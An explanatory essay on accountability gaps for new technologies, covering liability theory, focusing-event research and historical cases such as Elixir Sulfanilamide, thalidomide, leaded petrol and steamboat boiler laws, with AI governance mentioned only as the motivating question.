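# How courts, insurers, standards bodies and regulators caught up with fast-moving technologies, and when they did not

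## What does it mean for accountability to catch up with a technology?

Accountability for a technology means that the people who make and sell it have to answer for the harm it does. In most industrial countries, five kinds of institution hold them to account: courts, insurers, standards bodies, regulators and accident investigators. A new industry usually grows faster than these institutions do. Steam boilers, cars, asbestos and cigarettes all spread widely, and injured or killed people for decades, before anyone could make their producers prevent the harm or pay for it. Institutions gained that power over aviation much sooner, and they still lack it over most software. An "accountability gap" here means that a technology causes known harm at scale and no institution can make its producers prevent it or pay for it.

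Artificial intelligence has revived interest in how such gaps closed, because people already argue for particular AI rules by pointing to older technologies. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) examined nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering and found no perfect analogue for AI. That is a reason to compare many cases rather than rely on one, and to use terms consistently across them.

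### The five institutions

Courts act after harm has occurred, when an injured person sues and a judge or jury decides whether the producer must pay damages. Liability, the legal duty to pay, has two main forms. Under the negligence rule, a producer pays only if it took less than "due care", the level of care the law expects, while under strict liability it pays whether or not it was careless. Damages compensate the victim, and the prospect of paying them gives even firms that have not yet hurt anyone a reason to avoid accidents. Lawsuits can also show outsiders what a company knew about its product and when, because each side must hand over relevant internal documents during a stage called discovery.

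Insurers get involved earlier. An insurer takes on a firm's possible liability in return for a premium, and it wants the premium to reflect the risk. So it may set the price by the firm's own claims record (experience rating), require a safety device before selling the policy, or add an exclusion, a clause that removes a named risk from the cover. Insurers have no public authority, but they have leverage because many firms cannot borrow, sign contracts or lawfully operate without a policy.

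Standards bodies are committees, often of engineers from the industry, that write down safe practice, such as how to build a part, how to test it and when to replace it. A standard is voluntary until a law, a contract or an insurer requires it. Even so, the other institutions rely heavily on standards, because inspectors need something to check against, and so do courts deciding whether a firm took due care.

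Regulators set duties that bind before anyone gets hurt, and they enforce them with licences, inspections, recalls and fines.

Accident investigators look for causes, usually without any power to punish. *Risky Artificial Intelligence* (Lupo, 2023) describes how work on air accidents contributed to the "Swiss cheese" model, which treats each safeguard as a slice with holes in it, so that a disaster occurs when the holes line up. Such work also led the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for air travel, to introduce a six-level scale of language proficiency for pilots and controllers, which member states had to apply by March 2011. Lupo warns that a fight over who was at fault distorts the information that comes out and draws attention away from causes in the organisation rather than in one person. Because courts exist partly to settle fault, there is a case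 for keeping accident investigation separate from them.

### Why control tends to come late

The best-known account of the delay is in a 1980 book by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. He argued that while a technology is young, people could still change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his description of what follows: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology as it is, and people with a stake in it will defend it. Collingridge still thought control was possible. He wanted decisions that people could reverse, several technical options kept open at once, and systems of many small units rather than a few enormous ones.

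The "pacing problem" is a related complaint about speed. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it to ASU News as a situation in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation" (*The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). He worried that a statute written to last twenty years, for a technology nobody yet understands, might be out of date in six months. People often conflate this problem with Collingridge's, but the two need different solutions. Faster legislatures would ease Marchant's problem and would do little for Collingridge's, because they would still not know, early on, what to act against.

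Lyria Bennett Moses, a legal scholar at the University of New South Wales, doubts that law and technology are in a race. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) points out that this picture treats them as two objects moving along one track, and sorts the legal problems into four types. A new technology may need a special law to ban, restrict or encourage it. It may be unclear how an existing rule applies. An existing rule may cover too much or too little because its drafters never imagined the new case. Or a rule may rest on a premise that is no longer true. Only the first type calls, by definition, for new legislation aimed at the technology. Courts can handle much of the rest, and they cannot decline to decide a case merely because the law is unclear. When software arrived, American judges had to decide whether a program burned into a chip counted as a "writing" that copyright could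 protect. They disagreed, and Congress eventually amended the copyright code to settle the question, but until then courts applied the old law to software.

This objection seems right as far as it goes. A technology that no statute names is not necessarily outside the law, because producers may already be paying damages under old negligence law. But an old rule that covers the technology may still have no effect in practice if victims cannot prove their case or the defendant has no money.

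*Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that the strongest version of Collingridge's dilemma is false. Rules lag, "but control does catch up". Control worked best where the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar, as with a new engine that emits a known pollutant. It also worked well in nuclear power and civil aviation, where a small number of competent operators, or highly standardised designs, made it possible to build precaution into the equipment and the routine. It worked worse where the harm came from a newly discovered mechanism, where it depended on how people reacted to the technology, or where the technology was a diffuse capability with no clear boundaries. Parson concedes that this is a broad judgement, and counts letting harm grow and then catching up as success only if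 the damage is not sudden or irreversible.

### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) gives what has become a standard answer to why we have regulators even when old liability law can reach a new technology. It identifies four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the party causing the harm could pay for it, how likely that party is to escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

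Knowledge often favours liability. A firm knows its own plant better than an official does. A regulator that cannot tell firms apart has to set one standard for all of them, fitted to the average, so the most dangerous firms do too little and the safest do more than they need to. The advantage reverses when the authority knows something that firms do not, for example from data pooled across an industry. Running costs also tend to favour liability, since courts go to work only when somebody has been hurt, whereas inspectors must visit the careful and the careless alike. (Where an industry harms millions of people a little, though, millions of lawsuits would cost more than an inspectorate.)

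The other two considerations favour regulation. First, a disease may be hard to trace to the product that caused it, or the harm may be spread so thinly that nobody sues. Second, a firm may be unable to pay in full the damages a court might award, in which case economists call it "judgment-proof". Even a large company can be judgment-proof if the disaster is large enough.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts both problems into one line of algebra. Suppose liability is strict. A firm spends x on safety, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident happens it does harm h. The firm has assets y, and q is the chance that it will be sued and held liable. The firm then chooses x to make this sum as small as possible:

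x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Society would want the firm to minimise x + p(x) × h. Everything that goes wrong comes from the difference between h and q × min(h, y).

Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of harm, and the firm responsible has $2 billion in assets and a 25% chance of being held liable. If the accident happens, the firm expects to pay $0.5 billion (0.25 × $2 billion), a twentieth of the damage. A safety measure that cut the probability of the accident by one percentage point, say from 2% to 1%, would be worth $100 million to society (1% of $10 billion) but only $5 million to the firm (1% of $0.5 billion).

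| The firm's position | What it expects to pay if the accident happens | What the safety measure is worth to it |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to be held liable, can pay in full | $10 billion | $100 million |
| 25% chance of liability, can pay in full | $2.5 billion | $25 million |
| Certain to be held liable, has $2 billion | $2 billion | $20 million |
| 25% chance of liability, has $2 billion | $0.5 billion | $5 million |

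So a firm that thinks only of damages will turn down the measure whether it costs $6 million or $60 million, though it would be a bargain at either price. The firm stops spending on safety while one more dollar would still prevent $20 of expected harm. Better courts help only up to a limit, because this firm would face only a fifth of the damage even if every victim won. If the potential harm doubled to $20 billion, the bottom two rows would stay the same, so the incentive to take care stops growing just as the danger gets very large.

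The model leaves out customers, who may stop buying a product they can see is dangerous, and managers, who may fear prison more than bankruptcy. The form of liability matters too. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that when a firm's assets are limited, negligence gives it a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because a firm that takes due care owes nothing. Suppose the measure costs $8 million and a court would treat it as due care. Under strict liability it saves the firm only $5 million, so the firm declines it. Under negligence, a firm without the measure faces a 2% chance of an expected $0.5 billion payment, or $10 million, while a firm with it owes nothing, so the firm adopts it. If the firm had only $1 billion in assets, the $10 million would fall to $5 million, and it would decline the measure under negligence too.

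A judgment-proof firm, one whose assets could not cover the harm it might cause, has little reason to buy liability insurance. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. Seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses this person would never have to bear. The state can make cover compulsory, but the effect on safety then depends on what the insurer can observe. If the insurer can easily check that a safety device is in place, it can tie the premium to the device, and the firm will install it. If it cannot tell how well a power company trains its operators, a fully insured company has less reason to train them than an uninsured one with its own assets at stake. The state can also keep poorly funded firms out of the business, but Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this may exclude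 firms whose activity would have been worth the risk.

In the 1983 model, the best arrangement usually combines regulation and liability. Regulation sets a minimum standard, and the threat of lawsuits pushes riskier firms to exceed it. Because liability also reduces risk, the standard can be lower than it would need to be under regulation alone. But when q or y is small enough, liability adds nothing, and safety depends entirely on regulation. A statutory shield, a law that bars or limits lawsuits against an industry, deliberately makes q small.

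Shavell thought that the actual division of labour between courts and regulators was broadly sensible. He may have been right, but that is a judgement about where societies end up. The theory doesn't cover how long they take to get there or how many people are hurt on the way.

### Four dates

Measuring how long accountability takes to catch up with a technology requires four dates. The first is when the technology comes into general use. The second is when credible evidence of harm first appears, such as a medical paper or a series of explosions. The third is when a legislature, agency or court first imposes a binding duty on producers. The fourth is when the harm measurably falls.

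Closure is the point when a binding, enforced duty covers the main harm and producers change what they do. It can coincide with the first binding duty but often comes later. The lag is the number of years to closure, counted from either wide deployment or the first credible evidence of harm. The starting point must be specified.

The measured lag depends on which event is taken as the end point. Suppose a type of heater is in most homes by 1920, and doctors publish good evidence in 1935 that its fumes kill people. In 1950 a statute orders a warning label, but it creates no inspectors and requires no change to the design. In 1962 an agency with inspectors requires a vent, and manufacturers fit one. Deaths begin to fall in 1968. Accountability catches up in 1962, so the lag is 42 years from deployment or 27 from the evidence. Taking the statute as the end point would give 30 years or 15, and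 would credit the label with solving the problem even though the fumes kept killing people.

That is why a statute alone does not bring closure. It may address a side issue, lack a budget, or set a fine that is cheaper than compliance. Parson lists what controlling a risk requires: technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. A statute supplies the legal authority. The United States, for example, passed a law on steamboat boilers in 1838 and needed a stronger one in 1852. Closure can also happen without a statute, if courts make the harm expensive enough that producers redesign the product.

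The fall in harm should be dated separately because it is evidence of whether the duty works, though it can mislead in both directions. If a disease takes thirty years to develop, deaths will keep rising long after producers have changed their practices. Harm may also fall because people stopped using the product or because hospitals improved. The evidence is clearest when someone has traced the fall to the rule. Parson cites estimates that respiratory illness from coal-fired power stations killed 23,600 people in the United States in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, and attributes the drop to tighter controls, which reduced the deaths but did not end them.

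## Which disasters lead to new rules, and which do not?

Scholars of regulation often explain a safety law by pointing to the disaster that came before it. The political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), call this the "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event shows people what can go wrong in an unregulated market, the public gets angry, and elected officials pass a statute. Many safety laws did follow disasters, but plenty of disasters have killed people without changing the law, and a theory of disasters and rules has to explain both outcomes. *Policy Shock*, a comparative book on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, describes government responses ranging from cosmetic measures that hide inaction to much tighter standards.

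### Streams, windows and focusing events

Most work on the subject starts from a 1984 book by the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people involved in American health and transport policy. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) summarises Kingdon's idea that policy-making consists of three largely independent streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that people want government to address. The policy stream contains proposals, which specialists may have worked out years before anyone in power wanted them. The politics stream consists of the balance of parties, pressure from interest groups and the national mood. New law becomes possible during a short "window", when someone attaches a proposal to a problem while the politics is favourable. Kingdon called the people who do this "policy entrepreneurs". They can be officials, senators, campaigners or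 lobbyists.

A window may open because a statistic such as the unemployment rate gets worse, or because of a focusing event, which Kingdon said could "simply bowl over everything standing in the way". He used the term loosely, for disasters but also for symbols that catch on and for things that happen to policymakers personally. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist at North Carolina State University, limited it to disasters. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives his definition of a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that harm is coming to a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and officials at almost the same time. The event is called "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention it will get, so the theory is better at explaining the past than at predicting.

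The definition does explain some odd features of public attention. Flying is safer than driving, yet aviation produces more focusing events, because an air crash kills many people in one place while car crashes kill a few at a time all over the country. Slow harms are less likely to become focusing events for the same reason. Epidemics usually build up case by case, and DeLeo and colleagues argue that even COVID-19, which received a great deal of attention from Congress and the press, was not a focusing event in the classic sense. They also cite research suggesting that a single disaster seldom creates an opportunity for policy change, and that more often experience with the same problem accumulates over several events.

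Kingdon thought a disaster needed an "accompaniment", meaning ideas and worries already in circulation. Birkland's example is the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress quickly passed the USA Patriot Act, and the political right had wanted many of its provisions for years. The commission that investigated the attacks did not report until 2004, well after the main legislation. So a disaster can help pass a proposal before anyone has established whether it would have prevented the disaster.

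### What Birkland counted

In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. He measured how much the congressional agenda on each subject grew in roughly the two years after an event. He tried to explain the differences by the deaths and damage, the number of people affected, the news coverage, and the groups that spoke up. He also examined testimony to congressional committees.

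His model worked better for earthquakes than for hurricanes, possibly because witnesses testified about different things. According to Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, witnesses on hurricanes talked mainly about disaster relief, whether or not they had a particular storm in mind. Witnesses on earthquakes also talked about relief when discussing a particular earthquake, but otherwise they talked about the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, a federal effort to limit the damage in advance.

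The laws followed a similar pattern. After the Long Beach earthquake of 1933 wrecked school buildings, California passed the Field Act, which required stronger schools. After the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, it passed laws on fault mapping and hospital safety. Birkland found only one hurricane with a comparable influence on state policy, Andrew in 1992. Congress created a national earthquake programme in 1977 but no wind programme until 2004.

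Birkland attributes much of the difference between earthquakes and hurricanes to experts. Seismologists founded a professional society in 1906, while San Francisco's boosters were still playing down that year's earthquake, and structural engineers later joined them in pressing for a national programme. Hurricanes had a much smaller professional community. But it is hard to say how much of the result came from the experts, because the two hazards also differ in other ways. Earthquakes repeatedly hit one state, while hurricane damage was spread over many. Earthquakes also come without enough warning for people to leave, which makes people more willing to spend money beforehand. And engineers can strengthen a building without upsetting many people, while protection against hurricanes depends more on restricting where people may build.

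Another problem with counting hearings and testimony is that attention may not lead to any change. Birkland and a colleague found that after the Columbine school shooting of 1999, politicians and journalists blamed guns, video games, lax parents and underfunded school programmes. Congress enacted harsher penalties and more money for security and violence prevention, which were easy to legislate. Birkland now thinks that a disaster often obscures its own causes, because everyone with a favourite remedy immediately offers their own explanation of the event. He had once assumed that disasters make their causes clearer.

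### The Exxon Valdez

Oil spills are Birkland's clearest example of disasters leading to new rules. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had been arguing about oil spill law for fourteen years, partly over whether a federal statute should override stricter state laws. In 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which raised the limits on what shipowners had to pay, left the states free to demand more, and required double hulls on new tankers. The act also phased out older single-hulled ships over a period that ran to 2015.

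The two sides changed their behaviour before Congress in telling ways. Birkland found that environmental groups testified more often after the spill than before it, and were more likely to mention particular spills by name. Oil companies' representatives testified less often, and when they did come they spoke of spills as a general problem. They had good reason to avoid the subject of Alaska, since television had been showing oiled birds and blackened beaches in what viewers thought of as untouched wilderness. (After Three Mile Island, where the damage was invisible, the nuclear industry was happy to testify that its safety systems had worked.)

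Birkland suspects that the same spill would have mattered less in an industrial harbour, or twenty years earlier, when pictures travelled less easily. That is plausible, though nobody can test it. It is clearer that legislators had a head start in 1989, because they had been debating the issue for more than a decade and knew what they disagreed about.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the drug law of 1938

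The best-documented American case involves a medicine. Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, the federal government could seize adulterated or mislabelled drugs and prosecute their makers, but a company could sell a new drug without testing it first. In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, got President Roosevelt's permission to replace the Act. Officials of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), government lawyers and a few outside advisers wrote a bill in about ten weeks. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced it on 12 June 1933 and later admitted that he had not read all of it.

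One of the advisers, the law professor David Cavers, wrote a history of what came next, *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. He admits to being "a biased judge", but he is very informative about the opposition. Almost every congressional district contained some business that the bill would affect. Newspapers and magazines expected to lose advertising, and most ignored the bill. The *New York Times* seems to have put it on the front page only once in five years, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

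The law forbade FDA officials to spend public money on lobbying Congress, so they assembled an exhibition of products they could not remove from the market. A reporter named it the "Chamber of Horrors". According to the FDA's *1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, it included Radithor, a legal radium tonic that killed its users slowly. National women's organisations kept pressing for reform when other supporters became discouraged.

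Even so, the bill kept getting weaker. In 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 to limit the FDA to a single seizure of a mislabelled product unless the product was imminently dangerous. Cavers illustrates the danger with Banbar, a weed extract sold as a diabetes treatment. The extract was harmless in itself, but a diabetic who took it instead of insulin would die. The bill failed in 1936, when the House voted 190 to 70 against letting the FDA police health-related advertising, a job the Federal Trade Commission wanted to keep.

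In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee firm poisoned its customers with a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new and very effective treatment for streptococcal infections that had been sold as tablets and powder. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how a salesman for the firm, the S. E. Massengill Company, reported that people in the South wanted the drug as a liquid. The chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that it dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company sent out 633 shipments. A few animal tests or a look at the medical journals would have shown that the mixture was deadly. Many of those who took it were children with sore throats. Victims died of kidney failure after one to three weeks of severe pain.

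Cavers put the deaths at between 73 and somewhat over 90. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* gives a later count of 71 adults and 34 children. Many more people would have died if the FDA had not assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to finding the bottles. They and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. They had legal authority to seize the drug only because it was mislabelled. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none. Ballentine notes that the FDA could not have seized it if Massengill had called it a "solution". The firm's owner expressed regret but added, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part."

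The deaths led Congress to go further than the bill then before it, which might well not have prevented them. Cavers concedes that even the original 1933 version would only have given the FDA a sounder basis for seizing the elixir once it was on sale. Its drafters had to revise the law within the existing administrative framework, in which the FDA acted against products already on the market. Cavers later judged that anything more ambitious, such as a licensing system, would not have been politically practicable. Before the end of 1937, Copeland introduced a separate bill to keep any drug not generally recognised as safe out of interstate commerce until the Secretary of Agriculture had found that it was "not unsafe". Control before sale had become almost uncontroversial, and the Senate passed the bill in May 1938 without debate. A House committee put a fuller version into the main bill, which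 Roosevelt signed on 25 June.

The deaths had much less effect on the rest of the bill. In March 1938, only months after the poisonings, the Senate gave up on FDA control of advertising and left it to the Trade Commission, which did not want stronger penalties. Apple growers, who sprayed their fruit with lead arsenate and disliked federal limits on the residue, still obtained a special procedure for challenging regulations in court, though negotiators from the two chambers softened it. Cavers saw "seldom reason to doubt" that Congress would pass some law, because manufacturers feared losing their customers' trust if they defeated the bill outright, and so fought to keep it narrow instead.

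The tragedy narrative therefore explains the new-drug clause very well and most of the remaining provisions poorly. It probably also explains some of the timing, but it leaves out the officials who had spent years preparing for such a moment. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's later history of the FDA, stresses how skilfully the agency's staff used opportunities to extend their influence. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, used this one. He complained of having to proceed on a "technical and trivial charge", and reminded the public of two drugs that had been injuring people for years without prompting a law: dinitrophenol, which was still blinding and killing people, and cinchophen, a painkiller that destroyed livers.

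Wax (1995) writes in *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* that the law changed the FDA's job from confiscating bad drugs to overseeing the evaluation of new ones.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Under the 1938 Act it could begin selling after a fixed period unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who reviewed the application, repeatedly judged the safety data inadequate, which restarted the waiting period each time. The drug was still unapproved in late 1961, when doctors in West Germany and Australia connected it with severe limb defects in newborn babies. Thousands of children abroad were born with such defects. The United States had 17 known cases, mostly because the company had been giving tablets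 to doctors for "investigational" use. Ballentine credits the new-drug section of the 1938 Act with preventing a disaster on the European scale in the United States. That seems right, although Kelsey's persistence was also necessary.

Meanwhile, Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 because he thought its prices were too high. His 1961 bill would have forced companies to license their patents to competitors. It would also have made them prove that a drug worked, since Kefauver believed that patients were paying high prices for new products of little value. Other senators had stripped out much of the bill by the summer of 1962. Then, in July, the *Washington Post* ran Kelsey's story on its front page, and by October Congress had passed a strengthened version.

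*New Rules for New Drugs* points out that the law went far beyond the case that provoked it. Companies now needed the FDA's explicit approval, whereas before they could sell a drug if the agency did not object. They also had to show that a drug was effective, although nobody had complained that thalidomide didn't work as a sedative. Critics later blamed this requirement for delaying useful medicines. The bill no longer included compulsory licensing, which had been central to Kefauver's campaign on prices. His allies could present proof of effectiveness as a way to protect patients from bad drugs, but it would have been much harder to present patent reform that way.

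### A poisoning that changed nothing

In 1930, seven years before the elixir, thousands of Americans lost the proper use of their legs after drinking Jamaica ginger that a Boston firm had adulterated with an industrial chemical. Jamaica ginger was a patent medicine, popular during Prohibition because it was mostly alcohol. According to *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia*, a victims' association claimed 30,000 members. Most victims never fully recovered. The firm's two partners were fined and put on probation for illegal alcohol distribution and false labelling, and one eventually went to prison for two years. Prosecutors could not charge them with injuring anyone. The victims asked for federal compensation but did not get it, and public policy did not change.

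The comparison is useful because in both cases the manufacturer put an untested chemical into a medicine, and the FDA had no power to demand a safety test. Jamaica ginger hurt far more people but killed fewer. Its victims were drinkers, and their neighbours tended to think they had brought it on themselves, as did some of the victims. People found it easier to sympathise with a child who had been given medicine for a sore throat. The other big difference is that in 1930 no government-backed bill was waiting in the Senate, and neither Tugwell nor Copeland was pushing for one.

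### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol is a more troubling case, because the disaster fitted Birkland's definition in every respect, got a great deal of attention and was followed by a serious official inquiry. In 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey then formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the additive. In October 1924, at Standard's Bayway refinery in New Jersey, five men who had been making it died and about 35 others became seriously ill. Some hallucinated so violently that others had to restrain them. Newspapers wrote about "loony gas", and New York City and several other places banned the fuel.

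Most of the evidence on whether the fuel endangered the public came from bodies that the industry paid or had to rely on. The US Bureau of Mines, which had been testing exhaust fumes on animals with money from General Motors, announced within days of the deaths that motorists and pedestrians faced little danger. Independent scientists disagreed. At a conference called by the Surgeon General in May 1925, Yandell Henderson of Yale and Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on industrial poisons, warned that lead from exhausts would gradually build up in city streets and in the people who used them. They could not yet point to any member of the public it had killed. Ethyl's representatives replied that the additive was vital to the motor industry and that fears about it were no substitute for proof.

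Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of seven experts investigated. Over about seven months, the committee examined 252 men in Ohio, mostly drivers and garage workers, and compared those who used leaded petrol with those who did not. It found no clear cases of lead poisoning from the fuel among them. In January 1926 it reported no good grounds for banning leaded petrol, provided that proper rules governed how companies made and distributed it. Sales resumed that year.

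The committee openly said that a few months was too short to detect a slow poison, and it asked the government to keep studying leaded gasoline as more people used it, so it would be unfair to call its report a whitewash. Congress did not provide the money. For the next four decades, most of the research came from Robert Kehoe's laboratory in Cincinnati, which depended on industry funding, and Kehoe was also Ethyl's medical adviser. He held that some lead in the body was natural and that ordinary exposure stayed safely below the harmful level. Few people outside the industry had the data to contradict him.

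Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who had no connection with the industry's research, made the first serious challenge. He had needed extremely clean samples to measure the age of the Earth, and kept finding lead contamination everywhere. In 1965 he argued that Kehoe had mistaken typical lead levels for natural ones. He estimated that Americans had about a hundred times as much lead in their bodies as their distant ancestors.

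Health was only part of the reason the United States phased out leaded petrol. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required large cuts in other exhaust pollutants, and car makers decided to meet the requirement with catalytic converters, which are ruined by lead. The Environmental Protection Agency made larger filling stations sell unleaded petrol from 1974 and ordered refiners to reduce the lead in the rest. The Ethyl Corporation sued and lost in 1976, about fifty years after the poisonings at the Bayway refinery. The United States did not completely ban leaded fuel for road vehicles until 1996. In national health surveys, average blood lead fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, mostly because petrol contained less lead but partly because lead solder was removed from food cans.

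### Why Bayway and the elixir ended so differently

Sudden deaths and newspaper coverage cannot explain the difference, since both cases had them. The table compares the cases on four other points.

| Event | Whom people saw harmed | Link between product and main harm | Proposal available at the time | Organised sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Patients, a third of them children | Obvious within weeks | A general drug bill, but without the crucial clause | FDA officials, Copeland, women's organisations |
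| Thalidomide, 1961–62 | Babies, mostly abroad | Clear once doctors compared cases | A bill written mainly about prices | Kefauver and his staff |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | Wildlife and Alaskan communities | Obvious at once | Fourteen years of oil spill bills | Environmental groups |
| Jamaica ginger, 1930 | Drinkers, whom many people blamed | Clear within months | No government-backed bill | A victims' association with few allies |
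| Leaded petrol, 1924 | Refinery workers | Obvious in the factory, disputed on the street | Local bans | A few public health scientists |

Leaded petrol differs most from the successful cases in the third column. At Bayway, people saw acute poisoning in a factory, which could be remedied with better ventilation, closed equipment and careful handling. The disaster revealed almost nothing about the main harm, the slow poisoning of everyone else, so the industry could fix the visible problem and keep selling the product. The slow poisoning was also thinly spread and hard to trace, and on Shavell's theory lawsuits do little to deter that kind of injury. That left regulators, who had no independent evidence.

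The requirement that a remedy be "already drafted" is somewhat too strict. Copeland's staff and allies wrote the most important clause of the 1938 Act in only a couple of months, after the elixir had killed people. They could do this because a bill was already moving through Congress and experienced officials were available to say what it lacked. Having such people in place may matter more than having the right text ready. Kefauver's bill could still be used even though it was aimed at a different problem.

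We chose these five American cases because we already knew their outcomes, so we can't use them to determine which of these conditions is necessary. For instance, the elixir case differed from Jamaica ginger in having both sympathetic victims and a pending bill, so we can't tell from comparing them whether either would have been enough alone. The case of lead suggests that an inquiry held soon after a disaster can make matters worse if it examines a slow harm too early, finds little, and leaves the follow-up to the producer. The usual accounts of focusing events understate this risk.

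## How were steam boiler explosions brought under control?

Nobody doubted that steam boilers killed people, whereas experts disputed whether leaded petrol harmed the public at all. But engineers disagreed for decades about why boilers burst. A boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam under pressure. When the metal gives way, the hot water inside suddenly turns to steam, with enough force to wreck a ship or a factory. By the 1820s high-pressure boilers were driving steamboats on the Mississippi and the Ohio, and by the 1840s British industry was using thousands of them.

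### Why boilers burst

Many explosions came from low water. On early steamboats the pump that fed the boiler ran off the main engine, so it stopped whenever the boat did, while the fire kept burning. The water level fell, and the fire overheated and weakened the exposed metal. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that most explosions happened at or near a dock, which the stopped pumps help to explain. Poor iron, corrosion and overloaded safety valves caused other explosions. Engineers knew from experience that low water was dangerous, but not why. Some thought the water split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then ignited. Others thought that water hitting hot plates produced a sudden surge of pressure, and many blamed careless crews.

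In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to find out why boilers exploded. The grant, which had a proposed budget of $1,500, was probably the first the federal government made for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, worked through the theories one by one and blew up test boilers in a quarry. The team found that water did not decompose inside a boiler, and that injecting water into a hot boiler lowered the pressure. It also found that a boiler could explode violently without any sudden rise in pressure, so no mysterious force was needed to explain the explosions.

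Bache also sent Congress a draft bill. It would have specified which metals builders could use and how thick the plates had to be, and required inspectors to test each boiler with water at three times its normal working pressure. (A boiler that fails when full of cold water leaks or splits, and does not explode.)

### The law of 1838

On 25 April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, killing about 150 people, and Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that July. Despite the public outcry, the law left out almost all of a technical remedy that had already been worked out. *Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008) explains that owners had to get their boilers inspected every six months, but the inspector only had to find them "fit for use". A local federal judge appointed the inspectors, who lived on a five-dollar fee from the owner for each boiler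 inspection. Captains could therefore shop around among inspectors in the many districts their boats passed through.

Congress relied on the courts for the rest. A captain, pilot or engineer whose negligence killed someone could be charged with manslaughter. In damages suits, the explosion itself counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could rebut it. In ten years prosecutors brought 18 cases and won nine, but in six of those the defendants escaped some or all of the penalty. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

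Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents, reported in 1848 that the rule on damages had driven many respectable owners out of business and left the business "in hands less responsible". Shavell's theory of the judgment-proof firm would predict this, because a rule close to strict liability deters owners with assets to lose. Burke still wanted to rely on tougher liability, together with the safety requirements that marine insurers were starting to impose. But Mashaw cites the historian Louis Hunter's finding that by 1842 insurers had stopped covering steamboat losses caused by boiler explosions.

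### The law of 1852

The second law was less hasty than its timing suggests. Congress passed it 33 days after the *Henry Clay* caught fire while racing a rival on the Hudson on 28 July 1852, a disaster that killed at least 70 people. But a Senate committee had recommended many of the law's technical provisions in 1840, and Bache's team had recommended them before that.

By 1852 the law also had supporters in the industry. Owners on the western rivers wanted the government to take over the cost of inspections, though many on the east coast opposed the bill. Steam engineers in Cincinnati had asked Congress for a licensing system in 1844, and steamboat owners pressed for one too. Owners also persuaded Congress to drop the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence.

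The new act limited boilers on passenger boats to a working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch, and salaried federal inspectors tested each boiler every year at one and a half times its working pressure. The inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots and could revoke their licences. Builders had to use iron plate stamped with its maker and grade, and to lock one safety valve in a case where the crew could not tamper with it. Nine supervising inspectors met as a board to write further rules. The law covered only passenger boats, but some owners of exempt vessels asked for inspections, and the board also received requests to inspect locomotives and engines on land.

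Regulation caught up with passenger steamboats in 1852, 45 years after Robert Fulton's *Clermont* showed that steam power could work on the Hudson and 36 years after the first major explosion, on the *Washington*.

### Did the steamboat laws save lives?

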